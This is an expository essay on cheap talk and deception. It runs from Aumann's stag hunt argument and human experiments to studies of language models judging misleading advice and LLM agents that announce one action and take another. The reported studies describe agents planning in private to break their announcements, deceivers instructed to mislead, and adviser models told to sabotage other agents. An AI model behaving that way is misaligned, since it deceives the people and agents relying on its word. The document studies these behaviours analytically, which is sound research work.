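| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hunt hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

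Both hunters do best if both hunt stag, but hunting stag is risky. If a hunter thinks her partner will hunt stag with probability p, she expects 9p from stag and 7 + p from hare. Stag is the better choice only if p is above 7/8. It would help if her partner could assure her that he will hunt stag.

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that such an assurance is worthless:

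1. A hunter who plans to hunt stag wants the other to hunt stag, because she then gets 9 instead of 0.
2. A hunter who plans to hunt hare also wants the other to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7.
3. If saying "stag" makes the other more likely to hunt stag, a hunter with either plan will say it.
4. A message that speakers send whatever they plan carries no information about their plans.
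5. The listener can work this out, so he should act as if nobody had spoken.

"I will hunt stag" is self-committing but not self-signalling. The same is true of one firm's proposal to another that both cut output to raise prices, if each would keep to the deal as long as the other did. A firm that plans to cheat would also like its rival to cut output. Farrell and Rabin point out that such talk is nonetheless frowned on in competition law, on the suspicion that it works, and that experiments generally support this suspicion.

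The economist Joseph Farrell had already made the main objection in 1988. Aumann's argument is compelling if a hunter decides what to hunt before she chooses her message. If she speaks first and decides afterwards, the second premise is less secure. If she expects her partner to believe her, she gets 9 from hunting stag and only 8 from hunting hare, so she has no reason to lie. Hare is better only if she thinks the chance that he believes her is below 7/8. Hunters will therefore tell the truth if they expect to be believed, but may not if they expect distrust. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so logic alone does not determine which one people will have.

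Ellingsen and Östling's *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* gives another reply, based on level-k reasoning. It assumes that people tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. A level-1 speaker thinks that her partner chooses at random and ignores messages. She expects 7.5 from hare and 4.5 from stag, so she plans to hunt hare. Because she thinks her words will have no effect, she honestly says "hare". A level-2 speaker expects her partner to believe her, so she says "stag" and hunts stag.

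In this account, the message "stag" carries information because hunters who plan to hunt hare say so. This holds only if the hare hunters don't reason deeply enough to see any use in lying.

### What people do in stag hunts

Three experiments with people test the argument. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), 160 people in Manchester played ten rounds, with a new partner each time. In half the sessions, both players announced their intentions at the same time before choosing. One of the two games had the same structure as Aumann's. In the other, the safe choice paid the same whatever the partner did, so players who planned to make it had nothing to gain by misleading their partner.

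In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) let only one player in each pair send a message. To test Farrell's objection, he had some senders write the message before choosing their action and others afterwards, and the receivers knew the order. In *Communication in stag hunt games*, Agranov (2024) compared games with one speaker to games with two, and added a version in which only one player gains from the better outcome. The table shows how often both players made the risky choice that corresponds to hunting stag.

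| Experiment | Speakers | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, Aumann's structure | Two | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Clark and colleagues, no gain from misleading | Two | 2% | 70% |
| Charness, message before choice | One | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, choice before message | One | 16% | 38% |
| Agranov, both gain | One | 20% | 90% |
| Agranov, both gain | Two | 20% | 51% |
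| Agranov, only one gains | One | 2% | 27% |
| Agranov, only one gains | Two | 2% | 28% |

Clark and colleagues' results support Aumann. People announced the risky choice about equally often in both games, but they followed through only 45% of the time in the game with Aumann's structure, compared with 87% in the other. Even when both players had announced it, fewer than half of their choices matched.

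Charness's results support Farrell. When senders wrote their message before choosing, 94% of those who announced the risky choice made it, compared with 57% when they chose first. After a message announcing the risky choice, senders and receivers together made that choice 7% of the time in one group and 100% of the time in another. In a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of message, 79% of senders announced cooperation but only about one in ten of those cooperated, so feeling bound by their message cannot fully explain why senders in the first game did what they announced.

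Charness also tried Clark and colleagues' payoffs with a single speaker, and 84% of pairs reached the better outcome, so the payoffs alone cannot explain why so few pairs reached it in Manchester. Agranov's results suggest that having two speakers is part of the reason. Her pairs generally made the risky choice only if both messages announced it, which happened in 62% of cases. But an earlier experiment that Charness cites found the opposite, with 53% success for one speaker and 90% for two, in a game where players gained nothing by misleading each other. Differences between the participants, or between handwritten and computer messages, may also explain part of the gap between Charness's result and Manchester's.

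With one speaker, 92% of messages announced the risky choice when both players stood to gain. When only one player did, the share fell to 48% among speakers who did not stand to gain and, more surprisingly, to 38% among those who did. Agranov attributes the drop to players taking the inequality into account.

Aumann's argument works best for speakers who have already decided what to do. Most of Charness's senders had not yet decided, and since their partners generally believed them, keeping their word was also the most profitable choice. The same people might well mislead in another game. Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström tested eight games that people played only once in *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?* and found that speakers used messages both to coordinate and to deceive, and that the messages changed what listeners believed.

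### How far a listener should believe a speaker

Aumann's hunters care only about their own payoffs. Real speakers often care about the listener too, and the listener has to judge how much. Psychologists call this motivational vigilance, which means adjusting how far one believes a message by the speaker's incentives and goodwill. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, turned it into a calculation. The speaker weighs two rewards:

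joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

The number λ (lambda) measures the speaker's goodwill, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for one who cares only about the listener. The speaker chooses a message by applying the softmax rule to the joint reward that would follow if the listener took the message literally. The listener then works backwards from the message with Bayes' rule, which is inverse planning applied to words.

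Suppose a financial adviser can recommend a fund or say nothing. If the client buys the fund, the adviser gets a commission of 1. A client who buys gains 1 if the fund is good and loses 1 if it is bad, and the two are equally likely. If the adviser says nothing, both get 0. The softmax setting β is 2, and the adviser assumes that the client will follow any recommendation.

With λ = 0.5, recommending a good fund has a joint reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the adviser recommends it with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1) = 0.88. For a bad fund, the joint reward is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0, the same as for silence, so the adviser recommends it with probability 0.50. After a recommendation, the probability that the fund is good is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.50) = 0.64.

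| Goodwill λ | Chance of recommending a good fund | Chance of recommending a bad fund | Client's belief that the fund is good | Client's belief if there were no commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

A selfish adviser recommends both kinds of fund equally often, so the client learns nothing from the recommendation. The commission matters most in the middle row, where raising its value from 1 to 3 would lower the client's belief from 0.64 to 0.53. It hardly matters for an adviser with a lot of goodwill.

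The client can also learn about the adviser. Suppose the client starts out thinking that λ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.9, follows the advice, and finds that the fund is bad. A selfish adviser would have recommended it with probability 0.88 and a well-meaning one with probability 0.17, so the client should now be 84% sure that the adviser is selfish.

In the stag hunt, the formula implies that a little goodwill is enough to make "stag" self-signalling. Suppose a hunter plans to hunt hare. If her partner hunts stag because he believes she will too, she gets 8 and he gets 0, for a joint reward of 8(1 − λ). If he hunts hare, both get 7, so she wants to mislead him only if λ is below 1/8. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who plans to defect gets 5(1 − λ) if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, so λ would have to be above 0.8 to remove the temptation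 to mislead. This fits the difference Charness found between the two games, although his senders may have had other motives.

Oktar and colleagues found in an experiment that people became more vigilant when informants stood to benefit, as the model predicts. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) developed the work further. The model still makes the simplifying assumption that the speaker expects a listener who takes everything literally. A speaker who expects a vigilant listener might first try to look well-meaning, for example by giving honest advice when little is at stake.

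### Language models as listeners

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models are vigilant in this sense. Newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested, but the tests show which parts of the task are difficult.

In the simplest test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in an image. They then saw another player's number and could revise their answers. Sometimes the other player had offered the number as advice, and sometimes the model had secretly seen the player's actual answer. Both models moved less towards the advice than towards the secretly seen answers, which is sensible because only the advice could have been meant to mislead. They also moved less when the players were competing. When asked to reason step by step, they gave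 more weight to both kinds of number.

The second test used recommendations like the adviser's, in finance, real estate and medicine. They came from four characters who differed in how close they were to the listener, each with four possible incentives. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to rate how trustworthy each character was, how attractive each incentive was, and how good the recommended option was. They put the trust and incentive ratings into the vigilance formula and compared its predictions with the model's ratings of the options.

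The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and between 0.79 and 0.88 for three other large models. Predictions based on GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.93 with people's judgements, so the formula also describes people fairly well. Models trained to reason before answering had lower correlations, 0.71 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when the recommendation was addressed to the model itself, but −0.14 when the model was helping a user who had received it.

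The third test used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the product names removed. The correlations for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B were all below 0.2, and some were about zero. Reminding the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to 0.31 at best. The formula fitted better for short segments than for long ones, which suggests that the extra material distracted the models.

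A low correlation means that the models' opinions of the products did not follow from their own ratings of the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. The adverts did not necessarily fool the models, which may have relied on other evidence that the formula leaves out, such as how much the speaker seemed to know. Every speaker was also being paid, so incentives probably varied less than in the second test, which would lower the correlation even for a vigilant listener.

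A more practical test is whether bad advice makes an agent fail. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, three kinds of task:

- finding a safe download among websites that contained viruses;
- choosing the best of four online listings, one of which was a scam;
- choosing which of four proposed code changes fixed a security flaw.

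At every step, the agent received a message from an adviser, another language model. The researchers gave the adviser the right answer and hidden instructions either to help or to mislead. They told the agent only that the message was an outside suggestion.

Without advice, the agents succeeded in about 71% of tasks. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice cut it to about 31%. At these rates, following all advice is better than ignoring it all only if more than two thirds of advisers are honest. Models that did better without advice were not significantly better at resisting bad advice. The effect also varied widely, with malicious advice lowering Claude Opus 4.8's success by 75 percentage points on website tasks but by only 10 on code tasks. The figures for single models are rough because there were only 24 tasks, four of them involving websites.

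The agents could recognise bad advice to some extent. When the researchers asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 to 1 before seeing its results, every model gave malicious advice a negative average rating and helpful advice a positive one. This resembles Riemer and colleagues' finding that models could predict an opponent's move without using the prediction.

Robinson and colleagues address this by making the agent use these ratings. Their program prompts the model to rate each piece of advice, updates a Bayesian estimate of the adviser's usefulness, and compares that estimate with the agent's own ability before deciding whether to listen. With this program, agents facing a malicious adviser performed about as well as they did without advice, and agents given helpful advice kept most of its benefit.

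### What cheap talk does between language models

When language models play against each other, adding messages often changes the results. But this does not prove that the messages carried information about the players' intentions.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of agents choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. The payoffs were ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, and the first attack ended the game. Across 80 games with four models, including GPT-5, 65% ended in an attack, compared with 42.5% when the agents could send public messages.

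However, nearly all of these attacks came in the first period, with and without messages. The agents wrote their first messages at the same time as they chose their first actions, so neither had read anything from the other. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from knowing they would be able to talk. That may be a benefit of communication, but it is not a case of one agent believing another's stated intention.

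*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested whether messages make agents' behaviour steadier. Four small open models played ten rounds of each of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, presented in six contexts such as business and international relations. Without messages, the agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time. When each agent sent one sentence before every choice, this fell to 18.9%, and cooperation and average payoffs rose.

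Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and context, and less steady in five. Much of the average effect came from two models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3. Without messages, they switched actions in more than nine rounds out of ten, even in a game where cooperating is always the better choice. This switching was more a habit than a strategy, and messages largely stopped it. In the stag hunt, the game that matters most for Aumann's argument, messages reduced switching by 38.7 percentage points on average, but had almost no effect on one model, Falcon 3.

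Lorè and colleagues accept that a message might work simply as text that makes the model more certain of its next action. When they varied the messages while keeping the earlier moves fixed, Qwen's choices became less random and changed less from round to round. The effect of friendly or selfish wording also depended on what the partner had just done.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had copies of Gemma 3 12B play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one of three hidden instructions: to maximise their own payoff, to be benevolent, or to deceive. The researchers reversed one action in ten at random, so an apparent betrayal could be an accident. They then measured the information in a message, in bits, as the amount it reduced uncertainty about the sender's next action. One bit is enough to settle a choice between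 two equally likely actions.

Messages from benevolent agents carried 0.50 bits of information and messages from payoff maximisers 0.49, while messages from deceivers carried only 0.02. The deceivers mostly promised cooperation whether or not they were about to cooperate, as Aumann expected of his hunters. The payoff maximisers sent informative messages although nobody had told them to be honest, perhaps because they had many rounds ahead in which to benefit from trust. Communication also helped the payoff maximisers recover from accidents. After both players had defected, a payoff maximiser returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without.

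The deceivers did badly in this game because their partners stopped cooperating with them. In a second game, four players shared a resource that lasted only if enough of them gave up harvesting to maintain it. A single deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with messages, while each benevolent agent's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. A player in the prisoner's dilemma can stop cooperating with a partner who lies, but if the benevolent agents had stopped maintaining the resource, they would have lost it too.

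## Lies, broken promises and changes of plan

The deceivers in that last experiment were told to deceive. Usually a listener knows only that someone said something false or acted differently from what they said. This often happens without a lie, and people can also mislead each other without saying anything false. The man selling his car can illustrate seven cases.

| | What the seller does | Is it a lie? | Is he trying to deceive? |
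|---|---|---|---|
| **False statement** | He says the gearbox is sound. He believes this, but he is wrong. | No | No |
| **Lie** | He says the gearbox is sound, although he believes a mechanic's warning that it is failing. | Yes | Yes |
| **Broken commitment** | He promises to hold the car until Saturday and sells it on Thursday. | Only if he never meant to hold it | Only if he never meant to hold it |
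| **Honest change of plan** | He means to hold the car, but his job abroad falls through and he keeps it. | No | No |
| **Bluff** | He starts to walk away from an offer that he would accept. | No | Yes |
| **Misleading truth** | Asked about the gearbox, he says the car passed its inspection in March. It did, but the mechanic's warning came in June. | No | Yes |
| **Silence** | The buyer remarks that the gearbox must be fine, and he says nothing so that she will go on thinking so. | No | Yes |

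The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that they believe it. The statement may turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he thinks the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving the guards about where the man is.

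A speaker can also deceive by telling the truth. In an old joke, Pavel truthfully tells Trofim, who distrusts him, that he is going to Pinsk, so that Trofim will conclude that Pavel is going to Minsk.

Some lies deceive nobody. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, mentions letters of recommendation that overstate a candidate's abilities, where the reader may expect the exaggeration and discount it. Philosophers disagree about whether a negotiator lies by falsely saying "That is the highest I can go" when both sides routinely exaggerate. Thomas Carson thinks this is not a lie, because neither negotiator is vouching for the truth of such remarks. Sobel's definition would make it one, because it requires only that the accepted meaning of the words conflict with what the speaker believes.

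Sobel defines a bluff as misleading behaviour that the bluffer would not choose if the other side knew the truth. A large bet on a weak poker hand is a bluff, but it need not involve a lie, because the player doesn't have to say anything about the cards.

Silence is harder to classify. If the buyer believes the gearbox is fine, the seller's silence helps sustain that false belief. If she has never thought about the gearbox, his silence leaves her ignorant but not mistaken, and philosophers disagree about whether that is deception.

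Promises raise a further difficulty, because the buyer can't observe what the seller planned when he made one. But she can ask whether anything has happened since that would have changed a sincere seller's mind. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the seller makes promises he doesn't mean, and that such a seller would break 90% of his promises, while a sincere one would break 10%. A broken promise then raises the probability that he is insincere from 20% to 69%. If she learns that the job abroad fell through, however, and thinks 80% of sincere sellers would then break their promise and keep the car, the probability rises only to 22%.

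### Defining deception

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) defines deception as intending to make another agent believe something the deceiver believes is false, to achieve a further goal. The deceiver therefore needs a model of the other agent's mind, but it does not have to reason more deeply than the victim.

Ward, Toni and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, give a formal definition that applies to AI systems. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

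1. S intentionally causes T to believe φ;
2. φ is false;
3. S does not believe that φ is true.

They define belief and intention by what agents do and what they gain. Roughly, T believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. S intentionally causes this belief if causing it was part of the reason for S's choice. It was part of the reason if some other choice would have served S just as well had T been going to believe φ anyway.

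The third condition matters for speakers who have no view on the truth. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, Michael convinces Gertrude that a dangerous bridge is safe, though he has no idea whether it is. This is not deception under Sarkadi and colleagues' definition, because Michael does not believe that the bridge is unsafe, but it is under Ward and colleagues' definition, because he does not believe that it is safe. Counting such cases as deception seems better for AI systems. A sales program might learn which claims close a deal without keeping track of which are true, and its customers would be no better off than if it had known that the claims were false.

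The condition about intention matters in a case from Sarkadi and colleagues in which a true answer misleads. One agent wants another to reach a false conclusion, and could bring this about with a lie if the other believed it. It estimates the lie's chance of success by multiplying three numbers: the other agent's trust in it (0.4), its skill at reading that trust (0.8) and its confidence in its model of the other agent's mind (0.8). The result is 0.26, but this cautious agent requires at least 0.75, so it tells the truth. The other agent is sceptical, takes the answer for a lie, believes the opposite and so reaches the false conclusion anyway. The would-be deceiver gets what it wanted, but by Ward and colleagues' definition it did not deceive, because it did not give the answer for that purpose.

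Intention is also the part of the definition people are most likely to dispute when the speaker is a machine. Suppose a program trained to earn commission tells every customer that another buyer is coming this afternoon. One observer thinks the program wants customers to believe this, and another thinks it merely repeats a phrase that has worked before. Ward and colleagues' approach makes this disagreement easier to resolve. If the phrase earns commission only because customers believe in the rival buyer, it would be useless with customers who already believed in one, so the program intends the belief. But an observer has to know the program's goal, and Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour alone does not reveal it. The test is therefore easier to apply in a game with known payoffs than to a language model in ordinary use.

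Sobel's formal definition avoids the problem by leaving intention out, although he too describes deception as deliberate. Under this definition, a message is deceptive if the speaker could have sent another that would have left the listener with beliefs closer to the truth. Suppose half of all used cars have faulty gearboxes. Sellers of sound cars always say "sound", and sellers of faulty ones say "sound" half the time and "faulty" otherwise. A buyer who knows this and hears "sound" puts the chance of a fault at one third. Her estimate is right on average. But if this car is faulty, the seller has still deceived her, because saying "faulty" would have raised her estimate to 1.

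This test is convenient for a listener, who suffers the same loss whatever the speaker intended. But it also counts some surprising cases as deception, including the true answer given to the sceptic. Given how the sceptic actually reacts, a lie would have left them better informed.

### Comparing plan, announcement and action

To find out whether an agent already planned to break its word, a researcher needs a record of the plan from before the announcement. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, obtained one from language-model agents by dividing each round of a game into three stages:

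1. **Private plan.** Each agent writes down what it intends to do, what it will announce and how it will react to the others' announcements. No other agent sees this.
2. **Public announcement.** The agents announce their intended actions one after another, and each sees the announcements made before its own.
3. **Action.** Each agent reads all the announcements, along with its own plan, and privately chooses what to do.

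The announcements are cheap talk. After each round, the agents see what everyone announced, did and earned. They then rate one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and each agent sees its own ratings when it plans the next round.

Comparing the three stages gives four patterns:

| | Action matches announcement | Action differs from announcement |
|---|---|---|
| **Announcement matches plan** | Honest | Impulsive deviation |
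| **Announcement differs from plan** | Planned to deceive, but kept its word | Planned deception |

The top right-hand cell, labelled "impulsive", can also include honest changes of plan in response to new information. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, each of five players decides whether to volunteer. A volunteer gets 0. The others get 1 each if anyone volunteers, but everyone gets −5 if nobody does. An agent might plan to volunteer, announce it, then hear three others announce the same and decide that it isn't needed.

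The classification is also less exact in games with more than two options, because an agent can plan one number, announce a second and choose a third. Shi and colleagues say they do not count such cases as planned, but their formula would include them.

### How often agents break their word

The study used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, all since overtaken by newer models. Agents running on these models played six games in groups of five, with ten rounds per game. In 18 of the 126 conditions, all five agents ran on the same model, and in the other 108, one or two ran on a different model from the rest. Each condition was repeated 20 times, which produced about 126,000 choices.

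The table covers the groups that used a single model. The first number in each cell is the percentage of announcements that the agents broke. The number in brackets is the percentage of those breaks that were already in the private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diner's Dilemma:** order a cheap or an expensive dish and split the bill equally | 97 (100) | 27 (98) | 98 (100) |
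| **El Farol Bar:** go out or stay in, when going is fun only if fewer than half go | 49 (32) | 37 (74) | 99 (100) |
| **Tragedy of the Commons:** catch up to five fish each, but all get nothing if the total is too high | 74 (54) | 54 (89) | 10 (28) |
| **Volunteer's Dilemma** | 29 (4.5) | 62 (44) | 66 (87) |
| **Public Goods:** keep up to five tokens or put them in a pool that grows by half and is shared equally | 26 (92) | 20 (92) | 88 (95) |
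| **Weakest Link:** choose a costly level of effort, when the reward depends on the lowest level in the group | 15 (76) | 0 | 25 (75) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude always did what it announced in the Weakest Link game, but usually did not in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama kept nine in ten of its announcements in the fishing game and almost none in the bar game. An agent's record of keeping its word in one game therefore does not reliably predict whether it will do so in another.

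Averaged over the 18 combinations, the agents broke about half of their announcements, and they had already planned about four fifths of those breaks. The clearest exception is GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5% of the breaks were planned. It broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and about a third from the fourth round on. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to take advantage of other volunteers. If so, it did this badly, since its average payoff was −0.73, which is possible only if nobody volunteered in at least one round in seven. Unplanned breaks also outnumbered planned ones for GPT-5.2 in the El Farol Bar, Claude in the Volunteer's Dilemma and Llama in the Tragedy of the Commons.

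The instructions probably raised these rates. They told the agents to maximise their own payoff and did not ask them to keep their word. The planning prompt also asked each agent separately what it would do and what it would announce, implying that the two might differ.

### When a broken announcement harms nobody

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama went against their announcements about equally often, but in opposite directions. The expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, and the cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. If all five diners order the cheap dish, each gains $3. A diner who switches to the expensive one gets $5 more enjoyment and pays only $1.20 more, because all five split the extra $6. If everyone reasons this way, each gains only $2.

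The GPT-5.2 agents mostly announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned $2 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned $2.99 on average. Each Llama agent gave up a personal gain and saved every other diner $1.20. This counts as planned deception under the study's categories because their private plans had already named the cheap dish, but it exploited nobody. The agents still did not trust one another, with an average rating of 1.07 out of 5, where 1 means that the other player will definitely defect or lie.

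Agents also became more honest without becoming more cooperative. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, every Claude agent announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. In the second round, only 6% ordered a different dish from the one they had announced, because nearly all now announced the expensive dish. The agents kept ordering it and earning $2. Their average trust rating rose from 1.00 to 2.92, presumably because their announcements had become more accurate.

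### Mixed groups

In groups that mixed models, some models earned much more than others. One Llama among four GPT-5.2 agents in the Diner's Dilemma earned $0.82 per round, while the others earned $2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62 each. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Claude and GPT-5.2 earned the same when playing together. Both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, but by the fourth round both were truthfully announcing the expensive dish.

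Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama behaved as though the others' announcements were binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as non-binding. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would. It did worse when it spoke last, after hearing all the others, which fits this explanation. When it spoke last among GPT-5.2 agents, its earnings fell to $0.23.

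Other results fit less well. In the all-Llama groups, each agent heard the others announce the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one anyway, so Llama does not always take announcements at face value. When two Llamas played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llamas also earned $2.85 more per round than the GPT-5.2 agents did.

A gap in earnings does not prove exploitation either. The largest gaps were in the El Farol Bar, although the paper's main text describes the gaps there as small. A single Claude agent among four Llamas earned 7 to 9 points more per round than they did. But the Llamas mostly stayed at home and earned about nothing, as they did when playing among themselves, so Claude's visits to the bar did not reduce their earnings. It is safer to conclude that an announcement may affect different models differently, and that designers who combine models need to test that combination.

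### Promises the agents did not make

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, an earlier study by the same group (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models on one-shot versions of the six games. The researchers told each model what it had supposedly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked for its action. They covered every possible combination of announcements in groups of three, four and five.

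On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers also sorted the departures by who would benefit if everyone else kept their word. Models departed from the announcement 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. The distinction is useful because a simple count of broken promises would combine the two cases.

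The main objection is that the models had not made these promises, because the scenarios assigned them. An agent that ignores announcements and always makes the choice with the highest payoff would choose the expensive dish in the Diner's Dilemma. Half of the scenarios assign it the announcement "cheap", so it would appear to break its word 50% of the time. In the Public Goods game, the same agent would contribute nothing. Five of the six possible announcements are for some other amount, so its rate would be 83%. GPT-5's rates in these two games were 50% and 83%, the same as those expected from an agent that had promised nothing.

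The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably break its own too. But an agent that chooses its own announcement can pick one it is willing to keep, as Claude did in the Weakest Link game. Running the same scenarios without announcements would show how much a promise changes a model's behaviour.

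### What a written plan can show

The one-shot study also examined whether the models showed awareness of breaking a promise. Another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 departures and rated each on a five-point scale. The lowest rating meant that the reasoning did not mention the announcement, and the highest meant that it considered, for example, that nobody would see the choice or that others might deviate too. Most models received mostly low ratings. The researchers describe this as unreflective pursuit of payoff more than deliberate deception.

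This seems to conflict with the repeated games, where the agents had usually planned to break their word. The difference may come largely from the prompts. In the repeated games, the agents had to write a plan covering both their announcement and their action. In the one-shot games, they had no planning stage and were asked only for an action and brief reasoning, so they had little opportunity to discuss a promise that someone else had written for them.

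Neither kind of text is a reliable record of what caused the choice. A promise can influence a model's choice without appearing in what it writes. A model can also write a plan that has little effect on its later decision, which is why Shi and colleagues call the premeditation "self-reported". In their design, each agent saw its own plan again just before it acted, so an agent that had written "announce cheap, order expensive" might have followed the plan simply because it was in the prompt. Editing some of the plans before the final stage would show how much the actions depended on them.

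## Concealed goals and hidden roles

The car seller who keeps quiet about his gearbox conceals a fact. An agent can also conceal a goal, by behaving as though it had a different one. Suppose the museum visitor wants to reach the café but knows the guard is watching. If he takes only steps that would be equally likely if he were heading for the exit, the guard's estimate of his goal does not change.

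### The cost of hiding a destination

Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, calculated how long a traveller can hide a destination and how much farther the traveller must go to do so. In their example, a convoy is taking an important person to one of several places, and an observer will send an assassin once she knows which one. The more the convoy has shortened its distance to a place since setting out, the more probable she thinks it is that the convoy is going there.

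Suppose there are two possible destinations on open ground, each 10 km from the start and 12 km from each other.

| Route | Length | What the observer believes | Distance left when she finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the real destination | 10 km | The real destination is more likely from the start | 10 km |
| To the point halfway between the two, then to the real one | 14 km | Both are equally likely until the turn | 6 km |
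| To the false destination, then to the real one | 22 km | The false destination is more likely until the convoy is halfway across | 6 km |

No route can hide the convoy's destination over the last 6 km, because there the convoy is always closer to the real destination than to the false one. The longest route therefore gets the convoy no closer before revealing its destination than the 14 km route does. But it may send the assassin to the wrong place, whereas an observer who thinks both destinations equally likely might guess correctly.

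Masters and Sardina also tested 50 problems on maps from video games, with three false destinations in each. The shortest routes averaged 216 units. Passing through a false destination raised the average to 375, but the method with the shortest routes among those that kept the observer deceived for as long as possible averaged 249, about 15% more than the shortest route. Even among the shortest routes, 78% still left a false destination at least as likely as the real one a tenth of the way to the point where hiding becomes impossible.

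This observer doesn't expect deception and considers only the convoy's current position. A person who saw the convoy drive through the false destination without stopping would realise at once that it was going elsewhere. People also learn from experience. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception for Robotic and Interactive Game Applications* (2019) reports that varying a robot's deceptive movements helped the robot keep deceiving people over repeated encounters. The planner in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) can change how strongly it favours the false goal during a trip, for example by exaggerating early and then easing off.

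Concealment has a more basic drawback than extra distance, because an agent that perfectly imitates another type earns only what that type would earn. To profit from its hidden goal, the agent has to depart from the imitation at some point, as the strategic sender in the ultimatum game did. But the departure may come too late for anyone to respond, or its result may be visible without revealing who was responsible. Hidden-role games make use of the second possibility.

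### Working out who is a spy

In a hidden-role game, some players secretly work against the group and the others must identify them. The five-player form of *The Resistance: Avalon*, for example, has three loyal players and two spies, who know each other's roles. In each round, a player proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes openly on it. If the proposal passes, the team members secretly choose whether the mission succeeds or fails. Loyal players must choose success, and a single vote for failure sabotages the mission. Three successful missions win the game for the loyal side, and three failures win it for the spies.

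Suppose you are loyal and the other players are A, B, C and D. The two spies could be any of six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD or CD. Each player appears in three of the six, so the probability that A is a spy is 0.5.

A and B now go on a mission, and it fails, which rules out CD as the pair of spies. If spies always sabotage, the five remaining pairs are equally likely and A is in three of them, so the probability that A is a spy rises to 0.6. The probability for C falls to 0.4.

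If the mission succeeds, the conclusion depends on how often spies sabotage. If each spy does so half the time, the probability of success is 1 when the spies are C and D, 0.5 when exactly one of A and B is a spy, and 0.25 when both are. Over the six possible pairs of spies, these probabilities sum to 3.25. The three pairs that include A contribute 1.25, so the probability that A is a spy falls to 1.25 / 3.25 = 0.38.

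| How often a spy sabotages | Probability that A is a spy after a failure | Probability that A is a spy after a success |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.60 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| One time in ten | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Never | (no failures) | 0.50 |

If spies always let missions succeed, a success is no evidence that everyone on the team is loyal. But each success brings the loyal side closer to winning, so the spies can't keep doing this for long.

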